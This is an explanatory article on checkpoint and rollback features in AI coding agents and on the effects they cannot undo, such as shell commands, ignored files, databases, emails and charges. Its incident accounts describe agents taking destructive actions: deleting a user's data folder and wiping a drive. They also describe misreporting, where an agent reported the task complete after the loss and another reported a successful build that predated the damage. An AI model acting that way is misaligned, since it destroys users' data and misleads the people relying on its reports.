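# Checkpoint and rollback features in AI coding agents and what they miss

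## What a coding agent changes, and what it means to undo it

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work on a real computer. It reads and edits source files, runs tests and other programs, and continues until it finishes the task or the user stops it. Widely used examples are Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Replit Agent. Agents make mistakes, so several of these products let the user return to an earlier point in the session. This feature has several names, including checkpoint, rewind, restore and rollback.

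A rollback restores part of the earlier state, often less than the name suggests. An agent that runs with a developer's ordinary permissions can change things far outside the project. Restoring an earlier version of a source file has no effect on a database row the agent deleted or an email a customer has already read.

### How an agent acts

A coding agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot open a file by itself. A conventional program called the harness does that for it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines the harness as the non-learned code around the model.

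Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that runs OpenAI's agent Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, a structured request for an action such as listing the contents of a directory. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the text and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, presents a teaching agent whose whole loop takes 18 lines of Python. A single session may go through the loop hundreds of times, according to Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files.

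Tools differ in how much of the work the harness does. With an edit tool, which is built into the harness, the model supplies a path and some new text, and the harness's own code writes to the file, so it can save the old contents before overwriting them. With a shell command, the model supplies a line such as `make` or `rm data.csv`, and the harness passes it to the operating system's shell, which starts a separate program. The harness receives the program's printed output but no list of the files it created, changed or deleted. Agents need the shell because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, the built-in tools cover only a fixed set of operations.

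Agents also call remote services, many of them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to tools that other programs and services offer. These calls take effect on someone else's machine. Codex can run its shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, but Bolin notes that this sandbox does not extend to MCP tools, which must enforce their own limits. Whether an action goes through MCP or the shell does not determine where it takes effect, because a database client that the agent starts from the command line can also reach the network and delete the same rows as an MCP tool.

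### The layers of state

The layer closest to the model is the conversation: the user's messages, the model's replies and the output of every tool call. The harness controls it completely. A model keeps nothing between requests, as Valente explains, so the harness has to resend the relevant history each time. If the harness leaves out the last ten messages, the model is back where it was ten messages ago. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) build their theory of agent execution on the difference between the conversation, which the harness can always truncate, and changes to the world, which are only partly reversible.

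The agent can also rewrite the project files in the directory where the user started it, because the user owns those files and the agent runs with the user's privileges. Most projects use Git, a version control program that stores a copy of each tracked file whenever someone commits. Git doesn't store files on the project's ignore list, which often includes large data files and files containing passwords.

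Other local files, such as settings in the home directory and globally installed packages, usually belong to the user or the machine's administrator, and the project's Git repository does not contain them. Among the incidents and demonstrated exploits whose scope Zhong and colleagues could establish, 42% involved harm outside the project. In one case, an agent installing an MCP server corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, and the user lost every server configuration and access token in it. People write public reports when something has gone wrong, so the 42% is a share of these cases, not of all sessions.

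A running process keeps part of its state in memory until it exits, and restoring the files on disk does not change that memory. Databases can be on the user's machine or outside it. A SQLite database is an ordinary file that the user owns. A hosted database runs on a provider's computers, and the agent can change it only through the operations its credentials allow.

An agent's actions can also reach outside services, such as a payment processor or mail provider, and the people who use them, such as a customer who opens a message. The main distinction in *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is between local state inside a sandbox and remote state that a service provider owns. The provider decides which operations to offer and may not offer an undo, and nobody controls what a reader does with a message.

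Rolling back the conversation and rolling back the files are separate operations. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's rewind menu can restore the code, the conversation or both. Anthropic's *File checkpointing* describes an equivalent function for programmers, which restores files but leaves the conversation as it was. Restoring only the files leaves the model's context describing edits that no longer exist, while restoring only the conversation leaves edits in the files that the model has no record of. Cutting the history to match the files also removes the record of the failed attempt, which might have kept the model from repeating it.

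### Restoration and compensation

The word "checkpoint" is older than coding agents. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) uses it for a saved state from which a process restarts after a failure. In a coding agent, a checkpoint is a saved record of some part of the state, and a rollback restores that part from the record. A checkpoint's coverage is the set of effects it can undo. For example, if a checkpoint consists of copies of three files, its coverage is changes to those files.

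Fault-tolerance researchers recognized the limits of rollback long ago. Elnozahy and colleagues observe that a printer cannot take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has handed over. In *The Transaction Concept*, the database researcher Jim Gray (1981) called such actions "real", meaning that they cannot be undone. He also described how people correct a completed transaction that turns out to be wrong. If the payroll system has underpaid someone, a second transaction pays the difference. Gray called this a compensating transaction.

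"Undo" can mean either exact restoration or a compensating action. If an agent breaks a source file and the user writes the old contents back, the file is restored exactly, byte for byte. If the agent charges a customer $50 by mistake and the user issues a refund, the refund is a compensating action, which counteracts the charge without erasing the fact that it happened. The customer has the money again, but the card statement shows both a charge and a refund, and the customer may have been short $50 for a week.

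Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the old state in full. Whoever is acting must already have the power to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition while the other two fail. Around these conditions they build a scale of five classes:

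| Class | What recovery takes |
|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing; the action changed no outside state |
| R1, restorable | Writing the recorded old state back |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that reaches an acceptable state |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the consequence |

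Restoring a file to its exact earlier state can erase changes made after the agent's edit. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file and a second writer change it afterwards, then tried several ways of undoing the agent's edit. Restoring the whole saved copy reproduced the original bytes but erased the second writer's work in every trial. A three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. The test was small, with four variants of one text and no simultaneous writing, but the loss under whole-file restoration does not depend on sample size, because the saved copy predates the second writer's work.

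It is hard to say how often agents do things that nobody can undo. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude label about a million tool calls from its public API, nearly half of them in software engineering. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The sample counts individual calls, so agents that make many small file edits in a row weigh heavily in it and probably lower the share. The share is higher among the tools available to agents. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 MCP tools and put 115 of them in class R4, more than half of the 203 that change anything. Their labels are unreliable drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, only 75 ratings matched the registry, and nearly all the others were more severe.

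### A sample session

An invented session makes the differences easier to follow. A developer runs a small web shop and asks an agent to fix a billing fault. In the course of the work, the agent

1. edits `app.py` with the edit tool;
2. changes another project file, which Git tracks, with the shell command `sed -i`;
3. deletes a data file that Git ignores, with `rm`;
4. changes a settings file in the developer's home directory;
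5. starts a development server that holds data in memory;
6. deletes three rows in a hosted database;
7. sends an email to a customer;
8. charges a customer's card $50.

Whether the developer can undo an effect depends first on who holds the old state and who may write it back.

| Effect | Who holds the old state | Who may write it back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `app.py` | The harness, if it copied the file first; Git, as of the last commit | The developer, or the harness on the developer's behalf |
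| 2. File changed by `sed -i` | Git, as of the last commit | The developer |
| 3. Deleted data file | Nobody, unless a backup or disk snapshot exists | The developer |
| 4. Settings file | Nobody, unless a backup or other copy exists | The developer |
| 5. Server | The operating system, only while the process runs | The developer can stop the process; refilling its memory takes a special tool |
| 6. Database rows | The provider, if it keeps backups or a history; anyone who copied the rows first | Anyone with write credentials; for a provider's backup, whoever the provider allows |
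| 7. Email | Nobody can hold the state in which the customer had not received it | Nobody |
| 8. Card charge | The payment processor and the banks, in their records | Nobody outside them; the shop can ask for a refund |

The first two effects look alike in the project directory, where each leaves one altered text file, but they differ in what happens to the old version. According to the GNU `sed` manual, the program writes its result to a temporary file and then renames it over the original. It keeps a backup only if the command supplies a suffix for one. After effect 2, Git therefore still has the text as of the last commit, but the developer's earlier uncommitted changes to the file are gone.

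The developer is allowed to restore the deleted data file but may not have a copy of its contents. For the database rows, the provider may well have the old values in a backup that the developer cannot open without the provider's help. The third condition matters for the rows as well, because the shop's other systems may have read the table while the rows were missing.

If the checkpoint dates from before the server started, the developer only has to stop the server to return it to that state. But returning it to its state twenty minutes later, when its memory held a set of test orders, requires a copy of that memory, which the project directory does not contain.

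Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) lists sending one as irreversible because the system running the agent cannot restore the earlier state alone. Waghmare and Sufi also put any intended delivery to outsiders in R4, even where the sender can delete the stored message. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Their test is whether the result is acceptable given what the user now wants, so the answer depends on what the email contained. A correction can fix a wrong delivery date, but not the exposure of a customer's password sent to the wrong address.

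The $50 charge is easier to classify as long as the processor offers refunds. Gray traced the practice of correcting an action with an offsetting one to bookkeeping, where accountants never alter the books. They mark the error and make a new entry to offset it. The refund is such an entry, but if the processor keeps its fee on the original charge, the shop still loses the amount of the fee.

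## How file checkpoints record and restore an agent's edits

File checkpoints record only files, so in the sample session they can help with at most the first four effects. Agents save the old contents in one of two ways. With edit tracking, the harness copies a file just before its own edit tool changes it. Claude Code does this, and Cursor appears to as well. With a shadow Git repository, the tool repeatedly commits the project folder to a hidden repository, separate from the developer's own. Cline, an agent that runs inside the VS Code editor, does this.

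### Claude Code: a copy before each edit

Claude Code starts a new checkpoint with every user prompt. Suppose the developer types "fix the billing fault" and the model calls a tool to change `app.py`. The harness copies the existing file before writing the new version. Anthropic names three tools that trigger this copying: Write, Edit and NotebookEdit, which changes the notebook files common in data analysis. Claude Code copies only files the agent edits, so a checkpoint of a project with 50,000 files may hold just one or two.

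The copies go into the `.claude` folder in the user's home directory, outside the project and its Git history. Anthropic notes that the files there are plain text, protected only by the operating system's file permissions.

To go back, the user types `/rewind` or presses Esc twice, and Claude Code lists the prompts sent in the session. After the user picks one and chooses to restore the code, Claude Code restores the old contents of each file the agent has modified since that prompt and deletes each file it has created since. If the first prompt asked for a refactor and the second for tests, rewinding to the second prompt removes the tests and keeps the refactor.

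A turn can contain hundreds of edits, but it has only one restore point, at its beginning. If an agent works for three hours on a single prompt and goes wrong in the last ten minutes, rewinding the code discards all three hours of edits. The user can still ask the agent to reverse the last few edits through ordinary editing, but this depends on the model reversing them correctly.

The menu lets the user restore files and conversation separately. After restoring the conversation, Claude Code puts the chosen prompt back in the input box so that the user can reword it. Two further options replace part of the conversation with a summary and change no files. According to Anthropic, the options to restore code appear only when Claude Code has tracked file changes to revert. If the agent worked entirely through shell commands, these options won't appear, even though the files may be quite different.

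Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. When it drops an older checkpoint, it deletes the file copies that no remaining checkpoint needs. It keeps the first copy of each file, which the VS Code extension uses to show all the session's changes. Checkpoints survive closing and resuming a session. A cleanup routine deletes them all about 30 days after the session last saved a snapshot, unless the user has set a different period. A rewind after that can fail with the message "No files were restored".

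Programmers who build their own agents on Claude Code get the same mechanism through a software library, the Agent SDK, where it is off until the program enables it. To rewind, the program passes the identifier of the user message that started a turn to a function called `rewindFiles()`. Messages that carry tool results also have identifiers, but they are not checkpoints, so a program can't return to the middle of a turn either. The program can rewind without a person's approval. One of Anthropic's examples stores the identifier of the latest prompt, runs a check on the agent's work and rewinds if the check fails. A program can also rewind later by resuming the session with an empty prompt.

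### The gaps in edit tracking

Apart from files that shell commands change, Anthropic documents three main gaps in Claude Code's coverage.

Claude Code's checkpoints leave out most edits by subagents. A subagent is a separate run of the agent, with its own conversation, that the main agent starts for part of a job. It uses the same edit tools as the main agent, so the harness could copy files before a subagent changes them. But checkpoints belong to the prompts in the user's conversation, and Claude Code usually doesn't add a subagent's edits to them. The exception is a forked skill, a packaged set of instructions that runs as a subagent, when it runs in the foreground. It then edits the project during the user's own turn, and a rewind undoes its edits as usual. By default, a forked skill runs in the background, and a rewind doesn't undo its edits. A developer who has the agent split a large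 refactor among five subagents may find that a rewind restores only the files the main agent edited. Anthropic advises using Git to revert the subagents' edits.

Checkpoints also miss edits made outside the session. The edit tool makes the copies, so the session doesn't copy a file when the developer saves it in an editor or a second Claude Code session changes it. However, Claude Code restores whole files, so rewinding a file that the session has tracked also removes any outside edits to it, as an unintended side effect. A rewind can also undo a shell command's change this way if the edit tool had already modified that file.

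Claude Code also skips files that it reaches through links. A symbolic link is a small file that contains the path of another file, and programs that open it usually open that other file instead. A hard link is a second name for the same stored data. Developers often have such links without thinking about them, because some configuration managers place symbolic links to shared settings files in a project, and the package manager pnpm places hard links to library files. If a rewind wrote old contents through one of these links, it could alter a file that several projects share. Before version 2.1.216, rewinds did write and delete through links. They now leave the linked file as it is, even if the agent changed it.

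Restoring fewer files to limit damage seems the right choice, but the user has to notice that some were skipped. After a partial restore, Claude Code shows how many files it skipped, but it writes their names only to a debug log, which the user must have switched on beforehand. The SDK version returns the count, which a program can check. It also skips a file if the file's parent directory now leads somewhere else, or if it can't safely read the copy.

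### Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, publishes less detail about its checkpoints. According to Cursor, the agent creates a checkpoint before making significant changes and records the state of all modified files. A support reply in the forum thread *Cursor 3* describes a simpler trigger, with a checkpoint for every prompt on which the agent changes code. An older version of Cursor's documentation adds that checkpoints cover the agent's changes but not the user's manual edits. These descriptions are consistent with edit tracking, but they don't explain how the editor copies the files.

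A user can click a checkpoint to preview the files before restoring them. Restoring changes only the files, and later messages stay in the conversation. Checkpoints are stored on the user's machine, separately from Git. According to an older exchange, *Checkpoint storage question*, checkpoints survive an editor restart but disappear when the user deletes the chat.

Cursor can also run agents in the cloud, but those sessions have no restore button. A reply in the thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option* says this is intended, because the agent makes its changes in a remote environment and not in the local project. In a local chat, the button appears on a prompt only if the agent edited files after that prompt and has finished its reply, and it never appears on the latest message. The button may also be missing because of a bug.

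Bugs can make a restore fail. In 2025 one user wrote in *Rollback to checkpoint stop working?* that a restore had removed the recent messages and left the code unchanged. Another user reported in *Cursor restore doesn't work* that a restore in a long chat had reverted only some of the agent's changes, and was promised a stability fix in the reply. Threads on the Cursor forum from August and September 2026 still have titles about missing buttons and reverts that do nothing. These individual complaints can't show how often restores fail, but they are enough reason to compare the files after a restore, because a shorter chat history doesn't mean the code was reverted.

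### Cline: a commit after each action

Git normally keeps its data in a `.git` folder inside the project. A shadow repository uses Git's option to keep that data elsewhere while still recording the project's files. For each version, Git stores a list of file names with a reference to the contents of each file. If a file has not changed since the last version, the new list refers to the contents already stored. A hundred checkpoints of a project in which the agent changed ten files therefore take far less space than a hundred copies of the project.

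According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, each time the agent finishes editing a file or running a command, Cline commits the current state of the project files to the shadow repository, and a marker for the new checkpoint appears in the conversation. The developer's own repository gets no new commits. Three edits in a row produce three checkpoints, and the user can return to any of them.

In *Cline's Backroom Git*, Alex Buzunov describes finding this hidden repository on a Windows computer, in the storage area that VS Code gives to extensions, with a separate folder for each workspace. Every checkpoint was an ordinary Git commit whose message contained the workspace and task IDs. Buzunov used standard Git commands to list the files that had changed between two checkpoints and to export a whole task as a patch. A developer who knows some Git could recover a file the same way if Cline's restore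 button failed.

The restore menu has three options. "Restore Files" returns the project files to the chosen snapshot and keeps the conversation. "Restore Task Only" deletes the later messages and leaves the files alone. "Restore Files & Task" does both. Before choosing, the user can open a comparison that shows the added, deleted and modified lines.

Roo Code also uses a shadow repository, and its *Checkpoints* documentation describes in more detail what happens on disk during a restore. Roo Code performs a hard reset, a Git operation that makes the recorded files match the chosen commit, discarding any later changes. It then copies all files from the shadow repository into the project. Files that the agent deleted come back, and the hard reset removes any file that a later checkpoint recorded but the chosen one did not. Roo Code warns that the user's unsaved changes are lost.

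### What a shadow repository catches and what it leaves out

An edit tracker has to record each change as it happens. A shadow repository instead compares the folder with the last recorded version, so it detects changes whether they came from an edit tool, a `sed` command, a code formatter or a subagent. This is why Cline can restore a project file that a shell command changed and Claude Code normally can't. But the comparison doesn't show who made a change. If the developer fixes a typo by hand while the agent is working, the next commit includes the fix along with the agent's edits, and restoring an earlier checkpoint removes it.

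The result also depends on when the tool commits and which files it tells Git to ignore. IBM's *Checkpoints*, for its coding agent Bob, and Docker's *Snapshots*, for Docker Agent, show how much these choices vary.

| Tool | When it records the folder | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | After each edit or command | Its documentation lists no exclusions |
| Roo Code | When a task begins, files change or commands run | Files that `.gitignore` lists; dependencies, build output, media, archives, databases, logs and `.env` files |
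| IBM Bob | When a task begins and before file edits, but not before commands | The same as Roo Code, plus large files that the project handles through Git LFS |
| Docker Agent | At the start and end of a turn, if files have changed | Files that Git ignores; new files over 2 MiB; everything outside the agent's working directory |

In the sample session, Bob would record the project before the edit to `app.py` but not again before `sed` changed the next file. Restoring that checkpoint repairs the second file but also undoes the edit to `app.py`, which may have been correct. Cline commits after each action, so its user can restore the project to its state after the edit but before the `sed` command.

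A shadow repository cannot restore a file it never recorded, and it leaves out the files listed in the project's `.gitignore` unless the tool overrides it. Roo Code and Bob follow `.gitignore`, and Docker Agent copies its rules into the shadow repository before every snapshot. Excluding these files makes sense for installed libraries, which can include tens of thousands of files that one command would download again, and for `.env` files, because a copy would put passwords in a second place. But `.gitignore` also tends to cover uploaded images, local databases and other data that exists nowhere else.

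Cline describes its checkpoints as capturing everything, "including files not tracked by Git", which could mean new files, ignored files or both. A shadow repository will normally pick up a new source file that the developer hasn't yet added to Git, but Git skips ignored files by default. Buzunov found build output, which projects commonly ignore, in the differences between Cline's checkpoints, but didn't record whether that project's `.gitignore` listed it. A developer who depends on an ignored file should test whether Cline restores it.

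One Cursor user lost a Git-ignored folder in July 2026 and described the loss in *Include `.gitignore`ed files in checkpoint* (2026). The folder, `data`, held a self-hosted application's chat logs, characters the user had created and the private keys for a peer-to-peer identity. During a long unattended session, the agent wrote a new test that used this folder instead of a temporary one. The project's test code empties its data folder before each run, so running the test deleted everything in `data`, and the application then replaced it with a small set of default files. Later in the session, the agent noticed that files were missing, rebuilt the ones it needed and reported the work as complete.

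Neither Git nor Cursor's checkpoints had a copy. The earliest Windows disk snapshot was taken five hours after the deletion. Only one character survived, because it had its own GitHub repository and a backup outside the project. The user asked Cursor to add optional snapshots of chosen ignored folders before the agent runs commands. This account is one person's reconstruction, based partly on the agent's transcripts, but the timestamps and the default files left on disk support it. A tool like Roo Code would not have helped, since its shadow repository would have skipped the same folder.

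Checkpoints omit files outside the folder because Git doesn't scan them. If Docker Agent starts in a subfolder, it records only that subfolder. When run outside a Git project, it records nothing, because it relies on the existing repository to determine which files to include.

Nested Git repositories also cause problems. Git normally records a pointer to the inner repository instead of the files in it. Roo Code avoids this by temporarily renaming the inner `.git` folders. Bob turns checkpoints off for the whole project and notifies the user.

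Scanning and committing a folder after every action also takes time and disk space. Cline suggests that users with very large repositories consider disabling checkpoints if they notice a slowdown, so the projects with the most files are the most likely to have them turned off. Edit tracking largely avoids this overhead because its work depends on how many files the agent edits, not on project size.

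The editor and command-line versions of Amazon's agent Kiro differ in the same way. In the editor, a restore reverts the changes Kiro made after a given prompt and discards the later conversation, according to Kiro's *Checkpoints*. The command-line version uses a shadow repository, according to Kiro. Developers therefore can't always tell from a product's name which kind of checkpoint it has.

### Why the vendors still recommend Git

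Anthropic and Cursor both tell users to keep using Git. Anthropic describes checkpoints as quick recovery within a session and leaves permanent history and collaboration to version control. Cursor advises using checkpoints only to undo the agent's changes.

Claude Code deletes its snapshots after about a month, Cursor cleans up its checkpoints automatically, and Bob removes a task's checkpoints when the user deletes the conversation. A Git commit on a normal branch stays until someone deliberately removes it. Checkpoints are also stored on the same computer and under the same user account as the project, so a disk failure or a mistaken delete command run with the user's permissions can destroy both. Pushing commits to a server such as GitHub creates a copy that neither accident would affect.

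Developers can also use Git to reverse some changes that edit tracking misses, such as those made by subagents or shell commands, because a commit made before the session contains every tracked file. Commits also have an author and a message, which makes them easier for colleagues to review than a series of automatic snapshots.

An agent session can still disturb uncommitted work in the developer's own repository. In the thread *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a user reported that the editor had set aside all uncommitted changes in the middle of an agent session. Cursor replied that checkpoints never use those commands and that another internal operation appeared to be responsible. It said the changes were probably recoverable from the stash, where Git stores work that a user sets aside, and recommended frequent commits during long sessions until it fixed the problem.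 Frequent commits are a good idea even without the bug, because a commit can't restore work done after it.

According to Cline's documentation, checkpoints reduce the cost of a mistake to "nearly zero" and make it practical to let the agent edit files and run commands without asking. This is roughly true for edits to the project's source files, but it is poor advice for commands, because a command can also delete an ignored file, change something in the home directory or contact a payment service. Cline's restore button can't reverse the last two at all.

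### The sample session under both designs

In this example, the developer gave the agent the whole billing task in one prompt, with checkpoints on from the start, and now wants to undo everything.

| Effect | Claude Code | Cline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `app.py`, changed with the edit tool | Restored | Restored |
| 2. Project file changed by `sed -i` | Not restored, unless the edit tool had already modified it | Restored |
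| 3. Ignored data file deleted by `rm` | Not restored | Probably not restored |
| 4. Settings file in the home directory | Restored only if the agent used the edit tool and the file is not a link | Not restored |
| 5. Development server | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| 6. Rows in the hosted database | Not restored | Not restored |
| 7. Email | Not recalled | Not recalled |
| 8. Card charge | Not refunded | Not refunded |

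Each design covers changes that the other misses. Cline restores the file that `sed` changed because the file is in the project folder. Claude Code may restore the settings file because it saves copies of the files its edit tool changes, and Anthropic describes tracking all of that tool's changes without limiting them to the project. The restore may still fail if a configuration manager handles the settings, since these programs often put a symbolic link where the settings file would be.

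For effect 2, Cline can also recover more than the developer's own Git repository can. If the developer had edited that file all morning without committing, Cline's shadow repository would still have those edits, because it recorded the file just before `sed` ran.

Neither tool's checkpoints reach the last four effects, although some hosted platforms include databases in theirs, as Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes.

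## Why shell commands escape file checkpoints

Before a shell command runs, the harness often can't determine which files to copy. Afterwards, it has only the printed output and an exit code, a number that by convention is zero if the command succeeded.

Claude Code's checkpoints miss file changes made by shell commands, which Anthropic lists as a limitation. Kiro's checkpoints miss these changes too, along with changes made by MCP tools.

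The gap also affects how users review an agent's work. In *Agent edits made via the terminal (script/shell writes) don't appear*, a Cursor user reported that an agent had edited files by running a Python script. The changes were on disk and Git listed them, but Cursor's controls for accepting or rejecting edits didn't show them.

### From `rm` to a build script

A command's text doesn't always show which files it will affect. `rm data/orders.csv` names the one file it deletes, so a harness could in principle copy that file first. But the shell rewrites many commands before it runs them. It replaces the pattern in `rm data/*.csv` with the name of every matching file, and the variable in `rm -r "$OUT"` with its value, which an earlier script may have set. To get the list of files, the harness would have to repeat the shell's work. After the command runs, the harness has even less information.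 `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so deleting one file and deleting ten thousand produce the same empty output and exit code.

The command `sed -i 's/old_rate/new_rate/' billing.py` replaces text in a file, and again the file name is in the command. `sed` prints nothing here either, and its exit code is zero even if the text never occurred in the file, so the harness can't determine from the output or exit code whether anything changed. It could read the file afterward to get the current contents, but that wouldn't recover the old ones.

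A command that runs a build script may not even name the files it changes. Suppose the agent runs `make package`. The program `make` reads build instructions from a file called the Makefile and starts the programs listed there, one of which may be a script that starts another script. Before the command runs, the harness has only the words `make package`. Afterwards it also has whatever messages the scripts printed, which might be "Package created" with no mention of the source folder that the last script deleted.

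Zhong and colleagues built a 41-line project whose packaging command uses a Makefile to run a chain of scripts that delete the source folder, the README and the license. It is one of 11 projects they made, each with a routine command that has a hidden destructive effect. The destructive code is in a single readable script in some projects, and behind a Makefile, a longer chain of scripts or a compiled program without source code in others. The researchers asked four agents to run the commands without warning them about the effects.

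Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects. Google's Gemini CLI let it happen in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex's sandbox blocked each command, and Codex then asked the user whether to run it outside the sandbox. The question showed the command but not its effects, so the researchers didn't count it as preventing harm.

Copilot avoided the packaging trap by reading the scripts first, and Claude Code avoided another trap by decompiling a program. Both then asked the user what to do. Unlike a harness that only passes on text, a model can therefore check what a command will do before running it, but these models seldom did. The researchers designed the traps and used older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the results don't establish a failure rate for ordinary work or for current models.

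### A snapshot before commands on a list

One partial fix is to take a snapshot before any command that looks dangerous. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, Hermes Agent commits the project to a shadow Git repository before its edit tools write to a file and before it runs a shell command from a list of destructive ones. The list includes `rm`, `mv`, `cp`, `sed -i`, redirects that write output to a file, and the Git commands `reset`, `clean` and `checkout`.

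This covers `rm` and `sed -i` but not `make package`. Adding `make` to the list would help with that one command, but other tools would have the same problem. Many programs, including a script that the agent wrote a minute ago, can delete a file. The same program can also be harmless or destructive depending on its arguments and the files it reads.

Zhong and colleagues make this argument about the filters that harnesses use to decide which commands need the user's approval. Codex has 120 default rules and Copilot in VS Code has 122, each set in roughly 5,000 lines of code, but the rules only match text. Alan Turing's 1936 proof about the halting problem implies that no program can determine, for every possible script, whether running it will delete a file. Most build scripts are much simpler than the worst case, but to predict their effects, a harness would still have to analyze every program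 they start.

Hermes Agent takes at most one checkpoint per directory in each turn. In the sample session, the edit to `app.py` triggers that checkpoint and `sed -i` doesn't trigger another, so the developer can't return to the point between the two changes. But the checkpoint covers the whole project, so it still contains any source files that `make package` deletes later in the same turn. The list matters most when an unlisted command makes the first change of a turn, because Hermes Agent may then take its next checkpoint only after the damage.

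Some files are never in the checkpoint. Hermes Agent leaves out files over 10 MB and folders such as `node_modules` and `build`, and it skips any directory with more than 50,000 files. It doesn't snapshot the home directory as a whole. When the agent's commands run in a container, it takes no checkpoints, because the file paths belong to the container and not to the user's machine.

Even when a checkpoint has a file's old contents, the default rollback may not restore them. Hermes Agent's `/rollback` command tries to keep the user's own edits. Each time an edit tool writes a file, Hermes Agent stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. During a rollback, it skips any file that no longer matches its last hash, assuming the user has changed it. But shell commands don't update the stored hashes, so a file that the agent changed with `sed -i` doesn't match either. Under the rule Nous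 Research describes, the default rollback would leave the agent's shell edit in place and list the file among the user's hand-edits.

The user can add `--all` to restore everything, which overwrites real hand-edits as well. Hermes Agent takes another snapshot before it restores, so a user who loses work this way can usually get it back. It also restores everything automatically if it has no stored hashes for the project.

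Checkpoints are off by default in Hermes Agent because, according to Nous Research, most users never roll back and the snapshots take up a fair amount of space over time. Someone who learns about the feature after losing a file therefore probably can't use it to recover that file.

### A snapshot around every command

A harness that can't predict which commands are destructive can take snapshots around all of them, as Cline does. Salesforce's *Checkpoints* describes the same schedule for Agentforce, which saves the workspace to a shadow Git repository after each edit or command. Unnecessary snapshots take a little time and disk space, but that is better than losing a file because a snapshot is missing. If the tool takes snapshots before and after `make package`, it can also compare them and list the recorded files that disappeared, whatever scripts ran in between.

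Taking snapshots only after each step still leaves a small gap. If the developer edits and saves a file by hand and the agent's next command overwrites that file, no snapshot contains the developer's edit, because the last one was taken before the edit and the next one after the command. Background processes cause a different problem. The command that starts one returns immediately, but the process may keep writing files for an hour, and later snapshots will mix its changes with those of other steps.

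Frequent snapshots can't restore files outside the folder they cover. In the Cursor thread *Agent wiped D*, a user asked the agent to delete some files it had downloaded. The deletion failed because a program was using them. The agent then tried `rmdir /s /q`, a Windows command that deletes a folder and everything in it, but got the quotation marks wrong, so the command applied to the whole D: drive. The user lost about 80 GB, including almost all the projects in the workspace, and none of it went to the Recycle Bin. A shadow repository on another drive could have restored the workspace files it had recorded, but nothing else on the D: drive.

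The command in that case ran automatically. Requiring approval might have helped, but perhaps not much. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, about a similar loss, Cursor's support staff agreed that reviewing a command doesn't catch this error well, because the text looks fine until Windows interprets the path. They still recommended approving every shell command by hand and turning on Cursor's file-deletion protection, though they acknowledged that the protection didn't yet cover every variant.

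### When automatic approval turns checkpoints off

In Tabnine CLI, a command-line agent, checkpoints depend on the approval prompt. According to Tabnine's *Checkpointing*, when the model proposes to write to a file, the program takes a snapshot of the whole project while it waits for the user's approval. It also saves the conversation and the proposed tool call. After a restore, it proposes the same call again, and the user can run or skip it.

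Shell commands don't trigger a checkpoint, but an earlier checkpoint can still help because, as in Hermes Agent, it records the whole project. In the sample session, the checkpoint taken just before the edit to `app.py` also contains the old version of the file that `sed -i` later changed. If the agent had run `sed` first, there would have been no checkpoint to restore.

Many agents have a setting, often known as YOLO mode, in which they run every action without asking. In Tabnine CLI, this removes the pause for approval and, with it, every checkpoint. That seems backwards, because a user who has stopped checking each action needs a way to undo changes more than one who reads every prompt. Zhong and colleagues list automatic approval as a contributing cause in 80 of their 290 reports of losses.

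Checkpoints in Tabnine CLI are off by default, and the program deletes them when a new session starts. If Git is missing, they fail without an error message. Tabnine has stopped developing the program and plans to provide critical updates until December 31, 2026, so this behavior is unlikely to improve.

The differences between these tools are clearest when a shell command makes the first change of a new turn.

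| Tool | When it saves files | Old contents available after `sed -i` | Old contents available after `make package` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before its edit tools write | Only if the edit tool had already changed the file | Only for files the edit tool had already changed |
| Tabnine CLI | Before its edit tools write, if the user approves each edit | Only from an earlier checkpoint | Only from an earlier checkpoint |
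| Hermes Agent | Before its edit tools write and before listed commands | Yes | Only from an earlier checkpoint |
| Cline and Agentforce | After each edit or command | Yes, as of the previous step | Yes, as of the previous step |

For the last two rows, the file also has to be one that the shadow repository records.

### Fifty-four emptied source files

In *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a Google forum user called _Z11 describes losing work after asking Antigravity, Google's coding editor with a built-in agent, to refactor some firmware. The agent ran a line of Python to rewrite a batch of C files, a command that no list of destructive command names would be likely to catch.

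The line was supposed to read each file, transform the text and write it back. But it opened the file for writing before reading it, and in Python, opening a file in ordinary write mode empties it immediately. The program then processed the empty text and saved the result. It did this to about 54 source and header files, many of which ended up containing a single newline character. Git showed roughly 6,000 deleted lines.

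The agent had reported a successful build, but it had run that build before the Python command, so the build didn't test the damaged files. When the user clicked "Undo changes up to this point", nothing visible happened and no error appeared. The user restored the project from Git and lost whatever they hadn't committed.

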